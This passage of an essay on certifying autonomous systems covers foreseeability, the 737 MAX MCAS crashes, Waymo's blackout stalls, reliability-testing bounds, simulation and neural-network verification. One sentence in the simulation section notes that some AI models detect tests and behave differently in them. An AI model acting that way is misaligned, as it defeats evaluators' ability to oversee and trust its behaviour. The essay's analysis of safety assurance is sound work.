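Imagine a log of 10,000 unusual events, 40 of which are of kinds that occur nowhere else in the log. Remove one event at random and check whether the remaining 9,999 include another of its kind. In 40 cases out of 10,000 they do not. The next event on the road is in much the same position as the removed one, provided that it comes from the same source. The chance that it will be of an unseen kind is therefore about

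$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n} = \frac{40}{10{,}000} = 0.4\%$$

where $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen once and $n$ is the number of events. A fleet that records 10,000 unusual events a day should expect about 40 the next day of kinds that the log does not contain.

The estimate is remarkably economical, since it measures the incompleteness of a list without anyone knowing what is missing. It also depends on several assumptions:

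- The next event must come from the same distribution as the logged ones. A log from Phoenix gives no such estimate for London, and a summer's log may be a poor guide to winter.
- The events must be roughly independent. A single storm can produce hundreds of related events, which then count as hundreds of observations.
- Someone has to sort events into kinds. If the analysts file a sofa and a ladder together as "object in the road", they will find fewer kinds seen once and a more comforting estimate.
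- The log must contain what happened. If the car's sensors miss something and nothing comes of it, nobody may record the event at all.

Even when all of this holds, chance alone could easily move the result by a tenth of a percentage point.

The 0.4% figure also doesn't measure severity. The 40 new events might all be unusual litter, or one of them might kill somebody. The expected harm from unseen kinds of event is their probability multiplied by the average harm they do, and the method estimates only the probability. Developers could extend the removal argument by adding up the harm done in the 40 once-seen events and dividing by 10,000. But if the worst kinds occur less than once in 10,000 events, the log probably contains none of them, and the estimate will be far too low. Good–Turing reasoning can therefore show that a catalogue is still immature, but not that the missing entries are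 harmless.

### What "foreseeable" means, and to whom

A condition may be foreseeable even if no one has listed it. Before approval, aviation engineers decide which conditions count as foreseeable, and an applicant who has covered the agreed list has done what the authority asked.

Lawyers use the word "foreseeable" differently. In a negligence case, the court decides after the injury whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of harm, and the exact course of events matters less. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy took a paraffin lamp from an unattended manhole, the lamp fell in and exploded, and the boy was severely burned. The House of Lords accepted that nobody could have expected the explosion but still held the defendants liable, because burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable. By this standard, an accident involving a funeral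 procession can be foreseeable even if the robotaxi company never imagined that particular procession, as long as it could have expected its cars to meet lines of vehicles that don't follow the usual rules.

Under product rules, foreseeable conditions include what users do. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to assess the risks of both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Providers therefore cannot dismiss a risk just because their instructions forbid the behaviour that causes it.

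ISO takes a similar approach to drivers. For example, developers must consider a driver who falls asleep while using a motorway assistant that needs constant supervision, even though the driver is at fault. ISO excludes deliberate alterations to the system and use intended to cause harm, but the AI Act's definition doesn't explicitly exclude them.

Hindsight complicates any later judgement of what was foreseeable. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. When he asked them to estimate the odds as if they did not know the result, they tended to rate the outcome they had been given as more likely. Accident investigators also know the outcome, so they may overestimate how foreseeable it was.

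Courts try to correct for hindsight. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients had been paralysed in 1947 after disinfectant seeped into ampoules of anaesthetic through invisible cracks. Lord Justice Denning warned, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." The court held that the hospital was not negligent, because doctors did not know of the danger in 1947.

A useful test of foreseeability, then, is whether someone had the relevant information beforehand and could have combined it with reasonable effort. Both of the following cases depend on the answer.

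### Pilot responses and the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both aircraft had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automatic function. When a pilot flew manually with the flaps retracted and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air grew too large, MCAS adjusted the stabiliser, a movable surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It could act on a single sensor's reading. On both flights the left sensor read much too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down although no stall was near. If the pilots countered this with their trim switches and the high reading persisted, MCAS acted again after five seconds. On the Indonesian flight this happened more than 20 times in six minutes.

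Boeing had considered unwanted activation of MCAS. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, explains how Boeing assessed the danger. Following FAA guidance, the company assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately relieve the force on the controls and follow any memorised procedure that applied. It therefore classed the failure condition as major.

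If the failure condition had been rated catastrophic, its permitted probability would have been 10,000 times lower, and Boeing could not have let a single bad sensor cause it.

Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would have moved it, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. In the accidents, the false reading also set off the stall warning and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree. The crews faced several alarms at once, most of which did not point to the stabiliser, and their responses differed from one another and from what Boeing had assumed. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim after several activations and landed safely.

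Simultaneous alarms were easy to foresee. The NTSB quotes a neighbouring rule, section 25.1322, which requires that crews be able to understand alerts "under all foreseeable operating conditions, including conditions where multiple alerts are provided". Boeing's list included unwanted activation, but the simulator tests did not combine it with multiple alerts, even though one faulty sensor produced both.

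Some of the relevant knowledge existed elsewhere in the company. The House Transportation Committee's investigation of the aircraft highlighted a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took about ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". The test makes it hard to defend treating a prompt reaction by every crew as the only foreseeable case.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international panel of aviation authorities, also found that Boeing had changed MCAS during development without consistently updating the safety documents. Boeing had reused assumptions from an earlier aircraft without enough scrutiny, and without extra margins for conditions that the analyses had not foreseen. It had also removed information about MCAS from a draft of the pilots' manual, so the FAA board that assessed training needs was not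 fully aware of the function. The panel attributes accidents in general to human limitations, including limits on people's ability to imagine and anticipate situations, and in this case poor communication made those limits much worse.

AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* reports one of the NTSB's seven recommendations to the FAA, that safety assessments for large aircraft should consider how all possible flight deck alerts affect pilots' recognition and response. Congress then passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which, among other changes, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that command critical flight controls without an instruction from the crew. The FAA's 2024 guidance on section 25.1309 carries out another of the Act's instructions and emphasises clear documentation of failure modes and of pilots'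 response times to them.

These changes make assumptions easier to see and challenge. An authority can now ask for the evidence behind a response time instead of accepting that pilots react immediately. Better documentation helps less with assumptions that nobody realises they are making.

MCAS had simple, fixed logic, and pilots remained in command, so it was not adaptive and had little autonomy. If the manufacturer and the authority left an important condition off the list for such a system, they should not expect to do better with one that must interpret its surroundings throughout a city.

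### Unlit traffic signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had planned for this condition. Its cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Many of the cars still stopped in traffic.

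According to Waymo, the trouble came from an extra precaution. At an unlit traffic light, a car would occasionally send a remote worker a request to confirm that it could proceed, then wait for the answer. The company had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them.

Such an arrangement can fail abruptly when requests arrive faster than workers can clear them, and a test of one car at one dark junction would never reveal this. In a hypothetical case, 20 workers each need a minute per request, so they can clear 20 requests a minute. The queue stays short at 18 requests a minute, but at 25 it grows by five every minute, and after half an hour 150 cars are waiting.

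In a later filing, Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service, that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had little difficulty for the first few hours. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Over the whole period, it logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars drove on after over 96% of these stops, and people retrieved them manually after the rest. Waymo cautions that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

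City officials describe more serious effects. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's (SFCTA) account of a public hearing in March 2026, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits the filing. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. But its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to be a count of stops, not cars, since some cars stopped more than once. The Voice of San Francisco reports from the same hearing that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants.

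Waymo's explanation of the mechanism is plausible, and nothing in the city's account contradicts it. But the company's December post acknowledged only that slow responses had contributed to congestion, and did not mention the delayed ambulance or the blocked firefighters. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, called the incident an "operational management failure", as Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports. He pointed to the surge of cars needing help at once. Whether the fault lay in the car's software or the company's operations matters for assigning responsibility, but the problem belongs in the safety analysis either way, because ISO 21448 expressly covers remote assistance where it can affect a vehicle's decisions and lead to hazards.

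Waymo told the Commission that the circumstances presented a "novel challenge". In a Good–Turing estimate, however, a dark signal would have counted as a familiar event, because the log contained many of them. The number of signals dark at once was new, and it breaks the estimate's assumption that events are independent. Waymo knew that its cars sometimes requested help at dark signals, how many cars it had and how many people could respond. City officials had also documented dozens of obstructive stops by autonomous vehicles before the regulator approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023. A large power cut is a fairly ordinary possibility in any city, so it is reasonable to call this condition foreseeable, even allowing for hindsight.

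Waymo's changes include an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that the company can respond sooner. Staff can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This second change relies more on the car's own decisions at the junction. The thousands of successful crossings give some support for that reliance, but less for cases in which the car was uncertain enough to send a request.

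These fixes mainly address power cuts, and other unusual events have since stopped the cars. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of cars stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power, and one carrying passengers drove over a lit firework. Several more stalled on flooded streets in November, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

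Fireworks, floods and power cuts are very different causes, but all have left cars blocking a road. Planners can write a much shorter list if they list effects instead of causes, as aviation's functional hazard assessment already does. A robotaxi company can prepare for "many cars stop at once and emergency crews need the road" without predicting the reason. This approach covers many rare conditions, provided that the response works whatever the cause and the list includes every important effect.

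### Whether a narrow domain solves the problem

Defenders of certification reasonably reply that an applicant can confine the system to a domain small enough for experts to describe, such as a shuttle that follows one route through a fenced site at 15 km/h, in daylight and with no other traffic. Far fewer strange events can happen there, and the low speed makes most of them harmless. The applicant can then extend the domain step by step as it gains experience.

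The reply works for the shuttle, and it explains why equipment such as a stall warning causes so little difficulty. It is weaker for a city. "San Francisco, at all hours" is a narrow domain on a map, but it includes power cuts, Independence Day and floods. Operators can narrow the domain further. GSMinfo reports that San Francisco now keeps robotaxis away from large events by drawing a boundary on the cars' digital map (geofencing). But people can draw these boundaries in advance only for events they expect.

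A narrow domain also creates a new task, because something has to recognise when the system has left it. Let $D$ be the domain, and let $A(s,c) = 1$ mean that the system or its operator detects, in condition $c$, that the system is outside $D$. The applicant then needs

$$\big(\forall c \in D:\; B(s,c) \in I\big)\ \text{ and }\ \big(\forall c \notin D:\; A(s,c) = 1\big)$$

The statement in the left-hand brackets is easier to support than the original claim because $D$ is small. The statement in the right-hand brackets covers everything the applicant chose not to describe.

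Some operating limits are harder for a car to check than others. It can check its position, its speed and the time of day with simple instruments, whatever is happening around it. "No heavy rain" is harder, because the car needs a measure of rain that corresponds to what its cameras can tolerate. "No emergency scenes" is harder still, because the car has to recognise an emergency scene, and if it could do so reliably there would be less need for the limit. ISO describes the scene that a vehicle perceives as an incomplete and potentially erroneous projection of the real one. MCAS is a simple example of the danger, because a false reading activated it as though the aircraft were in the situation for which Boeing had designed the system.

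Sometimes no individual vehicle can detect that it has left its operating domain. Each Waymo car in the power cut encountered a dark traffic signal, which was within its domain. Only someone watching the whole fleet could see that hundreds of cars were requesting help at the same time. Waymo later added an alert that detects one kind of surge. How a system should respond after detecting an exit from its domain is a separate design problem, and stopping in the road is not always safe.

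A developer cannot narrow the domain simply by writing the limit in a manual. ISO treats activating the system outside its domain as misuse, but the developer still has to analyse that misuse if it is reasonably foreseeable. A limit that the vehicle enforces therefore shortens the list of foreseeable conditions more than one that relies on the user to obey it.

General-purpose AI agents are the hardest case for this approach. They take instructions in ordinary language and carry them out with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs code. Users can ask for almost anything, and the agent can receive almost any content from websites, documents and other agents. ISO's table of driving automation lists the domain of a fully automated Level 5 vehicle as "Unlimited". A general-purpose agent's domain is similar, but its tasks don't even share a common setting such as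 the road.

The legal concept of misuse also becomes less clear. The AI Act treats misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose, which includes the specific context and conditions of use. If a developer offers an agent for whatever a customer needs, it is hard to identify any use outside that purpose, except those the developer expressly forbids.

A company that deploys the agent can do more. Suppose a retailer uses the agent only to handle refunds, gives it access to a single order database, and has separate software reject any payment above €200. The retailer can then list nearly everything the agent can do and cap the loss from each payment. It still cannot list the conditions in which the agent will act, because customers can write any message. The retailer can therefore make a much stronger case about how much harm the agent could do than about whether it will handle every request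 as intended.

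## How much testing the claim would need

Even if the applicant and the regulator agree on what the system should do and in which conditions, someone still has to show that it behaves as intended in *every* one of them. A driverless car meets too many conditions to test them all, and testing a sample cannot prove that the car behaves as intended in the rest.

Testers usually make a statistical claim instead, that the system fails less often than a stated rate when it meets conditions at random, as it will in use. This claim is weaker than paragraph (a) of the aviation rule, which covers every foreseeable condition, and closer to the limits in paragraph (b). But it lets testers calculate how long they have to test.

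### The zero-failure bound

The calculation is simplest when no failures occur during the test. If a system's failures are independent and occur at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability that it runs for $t$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda t}$.

The testers want to show that $\lambda$ is below some limit $p$. If the true rate were exactly $p$, a perfect run could still happen by luck, with probability $e^{-pt}$, and a higher rate would make such luck less likely. To keep the chance of a misleading result at or below $\alpha$, they need

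$$e^{-pt} \le \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t \ge \frac{-\ln \alpha}{p}$$

For 95% confidence, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $-\ln \alpha \approx 3.0$, so the test must last about 3 divided by the limit. The limits below are the aviation limits for minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic failure conditions.

| Limit on failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Continuous running by one copy |
|---|---|---|
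| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Testers can split the testing among several copies of the system, but 1,000 copies running day and night would still need about 340 years to complete the last row. A single failure during the test raises the required testing from $3.0/p$ to about $4.7/p$. The bound also assumes that each condition occurs as often in the test as in service, and that testers notice every failure.

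Passengers could reasonably ask for the one-in-a-billion target, particularly since an aircraft has many critical systems. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft the target means about a one-in-ten chance that the failure will happen even once in 30 years.

### Attempts to shorten the test

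Software can be given a failure rate even though a program doesn't wear out and gives the same answer whenever it starts from the same state with the same input. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993), explains that the randomness comes from the program's surroundings, which supply inputs in an unpredictable order. Occasionally, one of those inputs triggers a mistake in the program.

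Repairing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement may not reduce testing to a practical amount. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers of a program that handles ten inputs a second would have to find and remove 23 bugs to reach a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. The last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

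Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the test records of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the developers had tested for 22 times as long as the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Frequent faults show up early, so the remaining ones are rare, and each repair improves the program less than the one before. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

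Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority's output. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version gets an input wrong, the others are more likely to as well. Engineers could measure how often the three networks in the runway alignment system fail together, but confirming a very low rate would take as long as testing the whole system.

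Littlewood and Strigini accept that some software has proved extremely reliable over many years in many copies. But even if developers achieved the target, nobody would know until the product had seen a great deal of service. Aviation's software standards require disciplined development instead of a measured failure rate, but Littlewood and Strigini think this falls far short of the assurance needed. They would rather design the aircraft or plant to depend less heavily on its software. British nuclear guidance of the time did this by assuming that safety-critical software fails at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it seems. Testers can check that software meets this rate by running about 30,000 demands without a failure.

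### What driverless mileage now supports

A driverless car has an easier target if it only has to match human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used the American rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The zero-failure bound then gives

$$\frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to complete the testing. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Ladkin, 2025), a post to a system safety mailing list, expresses disappointment that the report mentions neither of the 1993 papers, which had made the argument long before.

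The figure of 275 million miles assumes, favourably, that nobody dies in a crash during the test and that the human fatality rate is known exactly and stays constant, although that rate had fallen by more than a third since 1994. The human rate is also an average across all American roads and vehicles, including motorcycles. A test of this length without a death would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are 20% better, with an 80% chance of detecting that difference if it exists, would take about 11 billion miles. Showing the same improvement for reported injuries would take only 161 million miles, because injuries are much more common than deaths.

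When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that it adds about 50 million every quarter. Waymo's total seems to be the largest driverless total with a published crash comparison, and it almost equals the 275 million miles.

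But Waymo's miles include at least one death. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him. Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, and on that basis one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

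The evidence on injuries is much better. El Español reports that Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% rarer. The main peer-reviewed comparison, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers an earlier 56.7 million miles. Waymo, whose researchers carried out the study, says injury crashes at intersections were 96% rarer and those involving pedestrians were 92% rarer. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* puts the reduction in suspected serious injuries at 85%.

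These numbers come from the company, but outsiders have checked part of the record. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published its own study of about 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the result as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Clubic adds that crashes with injuries were 81% rarer.

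The human benchmark involves some judgement. Waymo takes it from police reports in the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be around three quarters. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot match the benchmark to the times of day its cars drive, although late-night driving is more dangerous. Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human driver may be distracted or have an old car, so the comparison may largely show the benefit of automatic emergency braking. This is a fair objection to the claim that the software drives better than an attentive person in a new car, but it matters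 less to a city that wants to know whether robotaxis will injure fewer people than current traffic does.

None of these problems seems large enough to explain the difference. The mileage therefore supports the claim that Waymo's cars, on ordinary streets in five American cities, have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver there. It does not yet support a comparable claim about deaths, and it is far too little to show that the cars meet aviation's target of no more than one failure in a billion hours. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles is about 13.6 million hours. Even a perfect record over that time would show only that failures occur less than about once in 4.5 million hours, a rate more than 200 times higher than aviation's target.

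### What more miles leave open

All these miles were driven in past conditions. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a reliability figure applies only to a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to use results from one environment to predict results in another. Waymo's five areas have no significant snow, so its record is little evidence of how it would perform in a Toronto winter. Results also vary between the cities sampled. In Waymo's data to March 2026, injury crashes were 90% rarer than for human drivers in San Francisco but only 62% rarer in Los Angeles. The IIHS study found a crash rate 4% higher than human drivers' in Austin.

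An average can also hide a condition in which the system always fails. Suppose that one arrangement of roadworks appears once in 5 million miles and that the car injures someone every time. This adds only 0.2 injury crashes per million miles. If the rate is otherwise 0.67, the total is 0.87, which is still 77% below the human rate, yet the car does not work as intended under every foreseeable condition. If the company then expands to a city where the same roadworks appear once in 100,000 miles, they alone will cause 10 injury crashes per million miles, nearly three times the human rate from all causes.

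Waymo's experience on freeways shows that a good average may reveal little about a particular weakness. In May 2026, according to Tucson.com, the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. Federal records showed no crash in Phoenix connected with freeway construction. Waymo's human benchmark covers only surface streets, so its safety statistics would not have exposed this weakness either. Philip Koopman argues more broadly in Infobae that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents.

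After a software update, the earlier miles were driven by a different program. Most updates presumably improve the car, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. They see only one way to become confident in the new version from its behaviour, which is to run it for a long time without a failure caused by the change. If Waymo issued a major update every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles at the current pace. If a version had no serious injury crash in that distance, the bound would put its rate below 0.18 per million miles, only a little under the human benchmark of 0.23. Anyone who adds together the miles from different versions has to argue that the changes between them were harmless. Whether a change is harmless is also the main question when a regulator approves an update.

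### Simulation and accelerated testing

Developers can gather experience much faster in a simulator. If 10,000 computers each ran ten times faster than real time, they would complete 3 billion hours in about three and a half years. Engineers can shorten this further by skipping the uneventful parts. Suppose that another car cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 miles. The simulator can then run nothing but dangerous cut-ins, and 300,000 of them without a crash stand for 3 billion miles of driving, as far as crashes from this cause are concerned. For several kinds of event, the estimate has the form

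$$\lambda = \sum_{c} w_c\, q_c$$

where $w_c$ is how often condition $c$ occurs per mile and $q_c$ is the probability that the system fails in it. Traffic records supply the first number and the simulator supplies the second.

Testers can save time by feeding a program its inputs without the waits that separate them in normal use, but how much time depends on the system. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to process it, could reach the one-in-a-billion range after 16 days of testing. A flight control program that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years, because it already processes inputs continuously and has no waits to remove. Each test also needs a way to judge whether the answer was right, which is difficult for perception because nobody can write a specification for it.

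The result applies to the simulated world, so someone has to validate the simulator. Engineers can replay recorded encounters and check that the simulated car brakes and steers as the real one did. This works well for common events, but there are few recordings of the rare, fatal ones, for which developers most need the simulator. The sum above also includes only the conditions that somebody listed. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS left out the false sensor reading, so repeating them would not have shown how crews would respond to the real fault. Some AI models can also detect a test and behave differently in it, in which case the results may be misleading even if the simulator is accurate.

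Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to handle such assumptions. Assessors estimate separately how likely an assumption is to hold, then treat the system as failing whenever it does not. For example, if they are 90% sure that a simulator is accurate enough, and the simulated tests would justify 95% confidence if it is, they can rely on only about $0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 86\%$. Running more simulations could not raise this above 90%. Simulation is more convincing when it finds a failure than when it finds none, because engineers can try to reproduce a simulated crash on a test track but have no similar check on a billion uneventful miles.

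### Adding prior confidence

The zero-failure bound uses only the test results. Assessors usually know more, because they have seen the design and how carefully the developers worked. In Bayesian inference, they express this knowledge as a prior, a probability assigned to each possible failure rate before the test, and update it with the results.

A prior that expresses ignorance leads to a strikingly simple result. If a program has run for $t_0$ hours without failing, Littlewood and Strigini calculate the probability that it will survive another $t$ hours as

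$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 and about one chance in a million of surviving another billion. A stronger prior gives a better answer, but that answer then depends mostly on the prior. To believe in a median time to failure of a million hours after only a thousand hours of testing, assessors have to believe in it almost as firmly before testing starts.

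Few engineers could honestly assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues developed for software in 2011, requires assessors to state only the few beliefs they can defend. The calculation then assumes the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

Consider a new driverless car, with the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the limit $p$. Before the road test, the assessors are 90% confident that the car's rate is no more than a tenth of this, and they claim nothing else. Call the 90% $\theta$ and the lower rate $\varepsilon$. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% exactly at $\varepsilon$, the highest rate it allows. It puts the other 10% just above $p$, where an unacceptable car is most likely to get through the test by luck. After $n$ miles without a death, the confidence that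 the car's rate is within the limit is at least

$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)\, e^{-pn}}$$

With these figures, it reaches 95% after about 76 million miles. The zero-failure bound requires 275 million, so using the prior reduces the driving needed by nearly three quarters.

The reduction in testing depends on the assessors believing that the car is much better than it needs to be. If they claim only 90% confidence that it is within the limit, $\varepsilon$ equals $p$, and the formula gives 90% however far the car drives. The method also helps little with aviation's target. If assessors were again 90% confident that the failure rate was within a tenth of the permitted rate, a system with a limit of one failure in a billion hours would still need about 95,000 years of operation without failure.

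A single death also reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, because the least favourable prior can then put the 90% at a rate of exactly zero, which the death disproves. Assessors can avoid this by also stating the lowest rate they think possible, but they have to defend that belief as well.

It is hard to justify the initial 90% confidence from past projects. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts from ignorance and sees a development method succeed in all $n$ attempts should give it a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ of succeeding next time. Eight successes would therefore give the required 90%. But a success here means a car with at most a tenth of the human death rate, and confirming that for one car by the zero-failure bound would take about 2.7 billion miles without a death. Assessors who want to start with that much confidence have to get most of it from analysing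 the design.

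## What mathematical proof can and cannot cover

A mathematical proof can sometimes establish that a system behaves as intended in every condition, which no amount of testing can do. For example, a two-line argument proves that the sum of any two odd numbers is even, while adding up a billion pairs would still leave others unchecked. Engineers apply the same kind of reasoning to hardware and software and call it formal verification.

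### Checking every case in a model

A proof needs precise statements to reason about, so engineers describe the system and its surroundings in mathematical terms. These descriptions are models. The engineers also write down a property that the system should have. They then try to prove that

$$M \parallel E \models \varphi$$

which means that the property $\varphi$ holds whenever the model of the system, $M$, runs in the model of its surroundings, $E$.

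In model checking, a program examines every state that the two models can reach together. For example, a driverless shuttle must never move with its doors open. The doors are open or closed, the shuttle is stopped or moving, the controller is waiting or about to leave, and a passenger is or isn't pressing the door button. These four conditions give only 16 states. The model checker starts with the parked shuttle, works out which states can follow, then which can follow those, and continues until it finds no new ones.

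If the controller checks the doors and releases the brakes one step later, a passenger can press the button between those two steps and the shuttle will pull away with its doors open. The model checker will find this sequence, which test drivers could miss for years. If the engineers make the controller lock the doors before the check and the model checker then finds no bad state, the property holds for every sequence of events in the model, including those nobody has thought of.

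The number of states grows quickly as components are added. Thirty components with ten states each have $10^{30}$ combinations. Model checkers can treat large groups of states together, but they still cannot handle big systems. In theorem proving, engineers instead look for a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every possible step, such as "the brakes are on unless the doors are locked". That statement is then true after any number of steps, however many states there are. Software can check each line of such a proof, but finding the proof may take experts years.

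The property to be proved must also be chosen carefully. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, point out that an automated air traffic controller could keep the airspace free of conflicts by grounding all aircraft. They want regulators to state how much traffic the system must handle, so that developers cannot rely on a proof of safety for a system that does nothing.

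### Which parts of an autonomous system suit proof

Fisher and colleagues divide an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer handles continuous, low-level control, as an autopilot does. The rules layer follows explicit instructions, such as the rules of the air. In the principles layer, the system reasons about situations that no rule covers, or in which it may be right to break one.

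The rules layer is best suited to model checking because it consists of discrete decisions that developers have written in symbols. If developers also program the system's goals and beliefs explicitly, engineers can check why it acts as well as what it does. For example, a car might exceed the speed limit because it has a false belief about the limit, which is a fault, or because speeding is the only way to avoid a crash, which may not be.

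Proof can also help with principles if the developers have made the priorities explicit. For example, a failing drone should cross a forbidden boundary and come down on empty land rather than obey the boundary and crash into a populated area. Engineers could prove that the software always ranks the two outcomes this way, but this would not show that the drone can recognise empty land.

The same limit applies to much of the rules layer. A proof might show that a car always stops when it classifies a light as red, but whether the classification is correct depends on perception, which usually involves a neural network. A proof about the whole car would therefore have to cover the network.

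### The ACAS Xu proofs

A well-known early proof of this kind concerned ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the system's advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft hardware, and found that neural networks of less than 3 megabytes could replace it. Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network might still give bad advice in an encounter that fell between the simulated ones.

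In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) aimed to rule this out for 45 prototype networks. Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses which network to use based on the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advice. The network then scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

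Each network has 300 nodes called rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A node adds up weighted values from the layer before it. If the total is positive, the node passes it on, and otherwise it passes on zero. Each node is therefore either on or off, and once the solver fixes every node's state, the calculation is linear. Engineers have had efficient methods for linear problems since the 1940s.

A toy network with one input $x$, two nodes and an output $y$ shows how this leads to a proof:

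$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

The property to prove is that $y$ never exceeds 1 when $x$ lies between −1 and 1. The solver looks for a counterexample, case by case:

- If only $h_1$ is on, $y = x$, so a counterexample needs $x > 1$, which is outside the range.
- If only $h_2$ is on, $y = -x$, so a counterexample needs $x < -1$, which is also outside the range.
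- If both nodes are on the boundary between on and off, $x = 0$ and $y = 0$.

There is no counterexample, so the property holds for infinitely many inputs after only a few cases.

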